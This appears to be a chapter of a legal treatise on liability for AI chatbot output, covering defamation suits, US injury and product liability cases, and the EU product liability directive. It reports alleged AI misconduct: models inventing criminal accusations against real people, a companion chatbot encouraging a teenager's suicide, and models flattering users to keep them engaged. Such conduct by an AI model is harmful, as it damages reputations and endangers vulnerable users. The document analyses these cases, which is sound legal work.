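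In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Congress has not enacted a successor. In September 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would instead give injured people a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A narrower version of the 2023 bill could avoid most of the objections by lifting immunity only for the part of an output that the service's own model contributed. Judges applying the material contribution test may reach much the same result without such a bill.

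## False statements about people: defamation by AI output

Defamation is the tort claim for a damaged reputation. Suppose the chatbot in version D of the painkiller case also tells the woman that her doctor lost a medical licence for selling opioids. The model invented this accusation, and no forum member or website ever made it, so the doctor can sue only the developer or a deployer. Even if Section 230 doesn't protect them, the doctor must prove every element of a claim that judges developed for human speakers.

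### The elements of the claim

To be defamatory, the words must state a fact. Judges ask how a reasonable reader would understand them, so it doesn't matter whether a language model believes anything. "The doctor lost a licence in 2019" is a statement of fact, while "I would find another doctor" is probably an opinion. The words must also refer to the claimant, which can be unclear if a model has mixed up two people with the same name.

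Publication means that at least one person other than the claimant received the statement. The woman received it, so the doctor can prove publication. But people often discover such falsehoods by asking a chatbot about themselves, and that alone is not publication. The developer may have logs showing who else received the accusation, but a claimant would normally see them only in discovery.

An American claimant usually has to prove that the statement is false. The doctor could do that with the medical register, but a vague claim that "patients have complained" would be harder to disprove.

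Most states allow a libel claim without proof of a particular financial loss, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*. But under the First Amendment, if the statement concerns a public matter and the claimant proves only negligence, the court can compensate only actual injury, which includes distress and humiliation.

The last element is fault. A private person such as the doctor must generally prove at least negligence. A politician or celebrity must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term has little to do with ill will.

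### Whose knowledge counts?

Eugene Volokh argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that AI output probably has the same constitutional protection as human speech, with the same exception for defamation. If so, public figures who sue AI companies must prove actual malice, which is a state of mind. They could never win if judges looked only at the moment when the model generated the statement, because the law doesn't recognise a model as having a state of mind and nobody at the company read the statement before the user did.

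Courts could instead ask what people at the company knew and did, as they already do with newspapers. A claimant against a newspaper must show that the people responsible for the article had guilty knowledge. An AI company has no reporter or editor for each answer, so a judge would have to decide which employees are responsible for what the model writes.

Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, describes a way to prove that a developer knew its model's accusation was false. Once a doctor has shown the developer the accusation and explained why it is false, the developer can no longer say that nobody knew. If it then does nothing and the model repeats the accusation to other users, a jury could find that the developer acted knowingly or recklessly. The developer can avoid this by adding a filter that blocks the accusation, without rebuilding the model.

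However, a complaint does not prove that an accusation is false. A doctor who had lost a licence might also complain, and a developer that blocked every disputed answer would hide true information. The judges in *Zeran* feared the same effect on forum posts. The risk is smaller for invented output, because the developer can check whether the article its model cites exists, and blocking the sentence removes no human author's work. A complaint also gives notice only of the statements it identifies, so if the model later invents a fraud conviction for the same doctor, the first complaint is weaker evidence that the company knew about the new falsehood.

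Private claimants can also argue that the company was careless before anyone complained. Volokh compares this to a claim over a product's design. A developer might be negligent, for example, if its software attributed a quotation to a newspaper without checking that the quotation existed, when it could easily have done so. He accepts that judges and juries without technical training would have to decide which designs are feasible.

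### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023, journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first said it could not open his link, but after more prompts it produced a summary that falsely said Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show about gun rights, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. ABA Journal reports that Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within about an hour and a half that this was false and never published the accusation.

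Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) sets out her three grounds.

The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. He knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and he had seen repeated warnings about errors. According to AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT had also told him that it had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed.

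The second ground was fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that releasing a model known to make things up was careless, but Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability. She also classed him as a public figure and found no actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters called no expert to dispute this.

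The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and the court could not presume harm without actual malice.

The plaintiff's case was so weak that the ruling settles little. A claimant who had asked for a correction, lost business and called an expert would avoid several of those weaknesses. Cason's reliance on industry practice could matter more. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that OpenAI is large enough to set the standard it will be judged by, while smaller developers may struggle to meet that standard.

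### Warnings on a product sold as search

If a general warning about errors always prevented liability, defamation claims against AI companies would nearly always fail. In *Large Libel Models*, an excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh argues that a warning cannot work as a waiver because the person the chatbot accuses has not agreed to anything, even if the user accepted the risk of error. Warnings can still affect how a reader understands the words, which is how Cason used them. This effect depends on the reader and the product, and Riehl was unusually well informed.

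The case of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is a better test of the argument. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The state had never sued the company. The false claims appeared in an AI-written summary at the top of the results, and the search box suggested a settlement when executives typed the company's name. The executives tried Google's correction tools without success, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025).

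These readers were choosing a contractor, not experimenting with a chatbot, and they acted on what they read. Wolf River can point to actual recipients and lost contracts. If the court treats it as a private company, it may need to prove only negligence. It sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and the case had moved to federal court by July, according to Today's General Counsel's *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations* (2025). The case was still pending in February 2026, when Baughman wrote in *Defamation by chatbot* (2026) that the sources cited in Google's summary did not contain the accusation.

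Google's help pages warn that AI responses may include mistakes, but few people read those pages before they search. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in 2026. He alleges that a false AI summary linking him to criminal offences led to a cancelled concert, according to Search Engine Journal.

Google made a version of the warning argument to a Munich court, saying that users know they must not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied in LG München I (2026) that a summary is complete in itself and gives readers no reason to check it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link. This is a good reply to any company that advertises quick, reliable answers and then relies on a warning in court. It is weaker where the warning is specific and appears beside the claim, as with ChatGPT's message to Riehl that it could not open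 the document.

### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 over false statements by its chatbot, including that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August, before any judge ruled on the claim, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI.

A conservative influencer sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October, including claims that he had raped a minor, abused an ex-wife who does not exist and shot a man in the leg. Google replied that he had misused its tools to produce these answers and had not named anyone who was misled, as Brittain (2025) reports in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*.

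On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Under Delaware law, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if the claimant could possibly win. Google had also accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

To show publication, Starbuck relied partly on the AI's own statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call its AI a habitual liar and then believe this figure. Adams let the allegation stand, along with the AI's supposed admission that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm people like him. Both statements are poor evidence, because a model generates claims about its maker's records or motives the same way it generates any other answer. Starbuck also alleges that two people asked him about accusations they had seen. His lawyer conceded that they would probably have to be named and questioned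 later.

His evidence of notice is more substantial. He complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and an employee who had tried to help him wrote that she had failed and was resigning. He then sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams distinguished *Walters* partly because she thought it possible that the letters had identified the same accusations and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who then did nothing.

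This is close to Volokh's theory, but Adams had not seen the letters. If the letters complained only about older falsehoods, Starbuck will find it harder to prove that Google knew about the new ones. He must eventually prove actual malice by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Google can also raise its warnings again once there is evidence of which users saw them.

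### Germany: an order to stop, without proof of fault

Under German law, damages generally require fault, but a person or company can obtain an injunction against an unlawful attack on its reputation without proving fault. Judges deciding whether to grant an injunction therefore don't need to determine anyone's state of mind. They mainly ask whether the statement is false and whether the defendant is responsible for it.

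In August 2025 Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaign group, which denied receiving any public money. LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court decision of 23 September, prohibited Grok's developer, xAI, from repeating the claim. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. In Germany the defendant must usually show that a damaging factual claim is true, and xAI had offered no evidence. The judges also noted that Grok describes its answers as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight.

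The Munich court went into more detail on 28 May 2026. Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a publishing house. The AI summary for that search began with "Yes", accused the publisher of trapping customers in subscriptions, and linked it to unrelated businesses. The summary's first source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, explains that German courts had long treated ordinary search engines as indirect contributors to other people's wrongs, required to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. The Munich judges instead held Google directly responsible because its AI had made new claims that none of the linked pages contained. For the same reason, Google could not use the EU hosting exemption. The judges reasoned that Google could compare a summary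 with its sources without contacting the websites' owners. Without direct liability, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since no website had made the accusation.

Some of the statements were opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false facts. The judges gave these opinions less weight than a person's because an algorithm had produced them and they expressed nobody's conviction. Volokh's approach would protect them as much as human speech.

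Google planned to appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Claimants do not always win. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected a case by plastic surgeons because the summary they disputed was not false when read as a whole. The court added that a false summary could breach competition law, given Google's dominance in search (PPC Land, *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*). A Berlin court took a different approach from Munich's in June 2026, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz, but that dispute concerned trade marks and imitation perfumes.

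### Data-protection complaints

The GDPR gives people in the EU another route. It requires personal data to be accurate and lets them ask for wrong data to be corrected or erased, even if the error does not harm their reputation. Companies cannot use these rights, as the Munich judges confirmed.

The Austrian privacy group noyb complained about OpenAI in April 2024 because ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about him but not correct the date. In March 2025 the group filed a more serious complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his sons. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. A warning about errors is unlikely to be a full defence, because a task force of EU data-protection authorities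 concluded in 2024 that such warnings do not by themselves satisfy the accuracy rule.

### Correcting a model

A false statement is harder to remove from a model than from a forum, where the post can be deleted, because a model usually doesn't store the sentence. It writes each answer afresh, so the accusation may disappear from one answer and return in different words when somebody changes the question. The company can retrain the model, but that is expensive and may not remove the error. By the time noyb complained on Holmen's behalf, ChatGPT had begun searching the web and no longer repeated the murder story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

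Filters are quicker but crude. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would stop mid-answer rather than write certain names, including Brian Hood's. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been imprisoned for bribery. Such a filter also hides true information and affects everyone with the same name. A narrower filter would block the name only when it appears with the accusation, but it might miss a paraphrase. If a developer has let others download its model, as Meta has with Llama, its filter won't change their copies.

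Search summaries are easier to control, because the company can change which pages the model uses or show no summary for a particular search. Google's summary about the Munich publisher had changed before the ruling, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the other business. The judges still granted the injunction because Google had not promised to pay a penalty if the accusation reappeared and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce it again.

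The Hamburg and Munich courts let the companies decide how to comply. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, payable to the state, and the claimants received no damages in these proceedings. In the American suits, no court has yet ordered compensation or correction. If Wolf River or Starbuck wins, the main remedy will probably be money, because the First Amendment makes judges wary of prohibiting future speech. Some judges will, however, prohibit repeating a statement that a court has found false.

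## Injury and death: US negligence and product liability claims over chatbots

The woman in version D of the painkiller case has liver damage, which defamation law doesn't cover. In the United States she would sue for negligence and product liability, as many people have done since 2024 over suicides, delusions, shootings and bad medical advice. Most of the rulings so far came before trial, so they establish which claims can go forward, not whether a chatbot harmed anyone.

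### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), by Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In her account, he began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He gave up basketball and spent more time alone in his room. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

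His parents confiscated his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the character what she would say if he could come home to her right away. The chatbot replied "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later. The case settled, so no jury tested this account.

### When an app is a product

Florida's strict liability rule covers only products, and the legal summary that its courts follow lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents of students killed in a school shooting sued the makers of video games and films that the gunman had liked. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the ideas a cassette conveys are not products, even though the cassette itself can be.

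Conway found a closer comparison in a Florida case about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial judge in that case treated the app as a product because the fault lay in how it worked, not in any idea it expressed. Conway likewise held that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and characters that stuttered like people and insisted they were real.

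The last of these shows how hard it is to separate design from output, because a chatbot's human mannerisms consist of words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of" the design defects. But every sentence a chatbot writes depends on its design, so that reasoning could turn almost any complaint about output into a complaint about design. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory. It is certainly less useful here than in the social media cases, where it separates the company's features from other people's posts, because a chatbot developer supplies both the features and the words.

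Conway decided only that some claims about the app could proceed, but some readers have overstated the ruling. Hilbert cites it as a decision that treated an entire chatbot as a product. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, describes the core issue as whether the language model itself is defective.

### Duty, and Google's part

Character Technologies argued that it owed Sewell no duty because it had no special relationship with him. Conway agreed that the company had nothing like a hospital's custody of a patient. However, Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk that they are in a position to control. Garcia's allegation that the defendants knew about the dangers before they released the app was enough to support such a duty.

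She had also alleged failure to warn, saying she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. Her claim of negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law can count as carelessness, relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. Conway let both claims proceed, along with one for deceptive trade practices, and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

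Google's position matters to any company that supplies a model to others. According to Garcia, Google had refused on safety grounds to release a chatbot that two of its engineers were developing. The engineers left to found Character Technologies, which used Google's cloud computing, and in August 2024 Google rehired them as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Conway let two claims against Google continue:

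- As a component maker, Google could be liable if it took a substantial part in building its technology into the app and this made the app defective. Merely having published similar technology would not be enough.
- As an accomplice, it could be liable if it actually knew that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product and gave substantial help. Google's own researchers had warned that people would read too much into a model's text. Its cloud services were also tailored to this customer, unlike Twitter's services in *Taamneh*, which were open to everyone.

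Goldman fears that any company offering a model could become strictly liable for the apps others build on it. That overstates the ruling, since Conway relied on an unusually close relationship, but a cloud provider could reasonably worry that she treated computing power as part of the product. Goldman also points out that Google might have shown at a later stage that somebody had fixed the early problems.

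ABC17 News reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed that Garcia had settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and it does not bind other judges.

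| Stage | *Garcia* | Version D |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Yes, for claims about the app's defects | A missing dose check may qualify; the advice itself may not |
| Duty | Yes, on the facts alleged | Likely, since developers know that people ask about medicines |
| Defect or carelessness | Not decided | She must usually show that a safer design was practicable |
| Cause | Not decided | She must show that a better answer would have changed what she took |
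| Free speech | Left open | The defence is weaker for a specific dose than for a story |

If the woman sued in California, her product liability claim might fail at the first stage, because Judge Kuhl held that social media apps are not products. A negligence claim doesn't require the app to be a product, so lawyers usually plead both.

### Raine and the other suits over suicide and delusion

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that over months of conversation ChatGPT gave their 16-year-old son information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its November 2025 answer, the company said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it, and that he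 had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use.

His parents' suit is now part of a larger proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy ordered 13 cases to be coordinated, although other accounts put the number at 12. One court will manage the shared evidence and legal issues, but each family must still prove its own case.

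The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers a motion in which lawyers discussed eight cases. Five involved deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Better protection for children would not have helped the three adults. Users who survived have also sued. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

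Plaintiffs filed more suits in October 2026, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. As of 1 December, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

The pending suit closest to version D is probably the one reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He says he relied on the answers as medical advice, so he doesn't need to argue addiction.

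In California, OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the state's highest court held that pastors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. The precedent is useful against the claim that ChatGPT failed to stop a conversation or alert anyone. It is much less useful against the allegation that ChatGPT supplied information about suicide methods, because the company's own product would then have added to the danger.

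### Victims who never used the chatbot

Some suits concern people harmed by a chatbot's user. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting. Law360 reports that the company argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack.

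American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. California's highest court made an exception in *Tarasoff* (1976), holding that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. A Florida appeals court refused to impose such a duty in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). OpenAI can argue that if Florida would not impose this duty on a psychiatrist, it should not impose it on a software company. The widow's better argument is that OpenAI not only stayed silent but also gave the gunman practical help, and that the ordinary duty of care applies to such acts.

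Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have stronger allegations about what OpenAI knew. Michigan Public (2026) reports that they filed seven suits in San Francisco, alleging that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" and that OpenAI did not tell the authorities. The flag would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had no warning about this user. The families must still persuade a judge that this knowledge created a duty to report.

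A broad duty to report would lead companies to report many innocent people. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of them are planning an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of those 900 but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 810 attackers and about 900,000 harmless users, including novelists and frightened teenagers. Requiring a report only after trained staff have reviewed an account and found a specific, credible threat would avoid most of those mistakes.

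### Whose choice caused the harm?

Courts traditionally held that suicide broke the chain of causation because it was the dead person's own act. Many now make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. The families' lawyers therefore stress the user's dependence and delusions as well as the chatbot's last messages.

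Foreseeability is easier to prove in general than in a particular case. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, or 630,000 people out of 900 million users. After publishing that figure, the company can't plausibly say it never expected vulnerable users. But the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, since many people with these conditions would use a popular chatbot anyway.

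A chatbot can also receive warnings that a game maker never does. In *Meow Media* the judges thought the gunman's reaction to the games was too unusual for their makers to foresee. A chatbot user may describe his state of mind over many messages, so his reaction may become foreseeable as the conversation goes on. However, foreseeing suicide is different from foreseeing murder. In November 2026 the New York Court of Appeals ruled for Meta, Google and Reddit in the Buffalo case because the families had not shown that the shooting was a foreseeable result of the platforms' design.

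The death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, raises both problems. The state case concerns his mother's killing, and a federal case brought for his estate concerns his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). In April 2026 Chief Judge Seeborg refused to halt the federal case in favour of the state one. Two juries could therefore hear about the same conversations and reach different conclusions about cause, because only one of the deaths was the user's own.

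Even if a company helped cause the harm, a jury may assign part of the blame to the user. Suppose the woman in version D has losses of $1 million and the jury finds her 60% responsible because she ignored the packet. She would receive $400,000 in California but probably nothing in Florida, where a 2023 law prevents claimants who are more than 50% at fault from recovering damages in most injury cases.

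### Does the First Amendment protect the answer?

Developers can make two free-speech arguments. The first is that the company is a speaker, because its staff choose the training data and rules that shape the answers. The second is that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever composed it. The defendants in *Garcia* emphasised the second. Goldman notes that a company making this argument need not call itself the publisher, a description that would weaken its position in a defamation case.

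Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of its young male customers. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she thought it had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" qualify. She drew on *Moody*, where Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company leaves the decision to an AI tool. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", but she did not rule that it wasn't.

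Her critics are more persuasive on this point. Goldman replies that speech means stringing words together, and that the only real question is who is speaking. AEI adds that the Supreme Court protected video games in 2011 because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue, as Sewell's chatbot did. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (Figueroa, 2026) cites scholars who think American courts need only ask whether there is speech, not whether there is a speaker.

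The main counter-argument, which Hilbert takes from the scholars Austin and Levy, is that words are speech only if the speaker knows what they are when saying them, and no developer knows what its model will write. This is a reasonable objection to the company's claim to be a speaker, but it doesn't defeat the listener's right, because people can learn from a text that nobody intended. For example, a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would plainly restrict what citizens can read.

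Even if a chatbot's output counts as speech, its developer may still be liable for injuries it causes. Doctors can be liable for careless advice and fraudsters for lies, although both act through words. Precedents about books are harder for plaintiffs to overcome. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's ideas as a product and held that the publisher had no duty to check its accuracy. The judges feared that liability would inhibit people from sharing ideas.

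The judges in *Winter* distinguished the mushroom encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They saw a chart as a technical tool like a compass, and the encyclopedia as more like a book about how to use one. They also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to yield the result it was designed for. An answer telling one woman how many tablets she can take looks more like the chart. A general essay on pain relief looks more like the encyclopedia, and Sewell's role-play more like a novel or a game. A chatbot developer also can't point to an independent author, unlike the publisher in *Winter*, which neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia.

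Defendants in cases about violence also rely on precedents under which speech that inspires a crime usually loses protection only if the speaker meant to incite imminent lawbreaking. Under that test, a developer would almost never be liable. Plaintiffs can cite *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), in which a radio contest sent teenage drivers racing to find a disc jockey and one of them forced another motorist off the road. California's highest court upheld a negligence verdict and rejected the station's First Amendment defence, although the station had not intended a crash. The Florida State widow has also argued that free speech cannot protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

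Plaintiffs reduce the constitutional problem when they ask for safeguards that leave adults free to discuss any subject, such as age checks or a prompt to call a crisis line. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, so Goldman's objection that the First Amendment prevents courts from demanding them at all was too sweeping. The Court did not, however, approve age checks for every kind of service.

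### Logs, tests and rejected safeguards

At trial, the lawyers would spend more time on the company's records than on the definition of speech. Chat logs record what the user asked, what the model answered and how the conversation changed over weeks, and they can help either side. Mathias Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appear 32 times in three of his son's sessions. OpenAI relies on messages in Adam Raine's logs that urged him to get help.

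Quinn Emanuel expects the record of how companies design, train and deploy their systems to become decisive. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer in version D had tested 10,000 questions about doses and found 40 dangerous answers. Software that checked each answer against official limits reduced these to 3 but also blocked 100 correct answers. The woman would argue that the developer knew of the danger and had a practicable way to remove most of it. The developer would reply that blocking correct answers could also hurt people, so the jury would have to weigh the two harms.

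The Raines make two allegations of this type. The first, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), is that OpenAI already used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the company will struggle to argue that blocking was impracticable, although song lyrics are easier to recognise than despair. The second, added in an amended complaint, is that OpenAI once instructed its model to refuse conversations about suicide and later changed the instruction to keep users talking. Any internal messages explaining that change would matter more than expert opinion about industry practice.

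Developers often improve their safeguards after a death. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use such an improvement to prove earlier carelessness, because companies might hesitate to make changes that could be used against them. California does not apply this rule to strict liability claims, which gives families there another reason to argue that ChatGPT is a product.

### The state attorneys general

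Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, but they filed separately, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe, particularly to parents, when they were not. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, and models that flatter users to keep them engaged. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

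OpenAI says it has built protections suited to users' ages and wants to work with the states on policy. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

The states can avoid some of the legal problems the families face. To prove deception, they generally have to show that a statement would mislead consumers, not that it caused a particular death. OpenAI's free-speech defence is weaker here because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But a company can argue that calling a product "safe" is too vague to be false. The states will do better challenging specific statements, such as the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and an allegedly unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, penalties would normally go to the state, not to the people who were hurt.

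### New rights to sue

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, gives some victims a more direct claim. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not those that only provide customer service. Operators must follow a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. For users they know to be children, they must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

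Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. Claimants don't have to show that the chatbot is a product or that the operator owed a duty, because the statute imposes one, but they must still prove that the violation injured them. The law would help little in version D because it has no rule about medical doses. New York's law has similar rules on suicide and reminders, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

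The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The federal and state attorneys general could sue too. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using contract terms to waive users' rights and leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

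For claims under the Act, judges would no longer have to separate an app from its ideas to decide whether it is a product. The woman in version D could sue over the dosing advice directly, though she would still need to prove that a defect caused her injury. Congress cannot remove the First Amendment defence by calling speech a product, so a developer could still cite the mushroom case. The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

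## The EU's product liability rules for software from December 2026

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 directive and makes software a product, whereas American judges still disagree about whether an app is one. EU member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Liability for defective products remains strict.

The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original date, 9 December, left products released that day under neither directive until the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed it. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. An update is generally substantial if it changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer's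 first risk assessment did not foresee and also increases or changes the danger. Developers replace their models often, so lawyers will probably argue about whether a new model is a new product or an update to an old chatbot.

### Software and the companies behind it

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists AI systems as an example of software in its preamble. The directive applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet, and whether or not they pay, as long as a business supplies it commercially. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

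Suppose the woman in version D of the painkiller case lives in the EU, and her chatbot is a health app that one company built on another company's model. She may be able to sue several parties.

| Defendant | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| The app company | As manufacturer, even if somebody else built the app and the company only put its name on it |
| The model's developer | As component maker, if a defect in the model made the app defective |
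| An importer or authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| A distributor | If no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request |
| An online marketplace | On the same terms as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think the marketplace, or a trader under its control, supplies the app |

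If both the app company and the developer are liable, she can collect the full amount from either. The developer can avoid liability if the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions. Terms of use cannot limit what either owes her. But a court can reduce her compensation if she was careless, for example by ignoring the packet.

### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider how the company presents the product, who it is for and how people will foreseeably use it, including some misuse. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a general notice that answers may be wrong would be a weaker defence here than it was in Georgia, where it helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. Unlike in many American design-defect cases, the claimant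 doesn't formally have to show that a safer design was practicable, though such evidence would still help.

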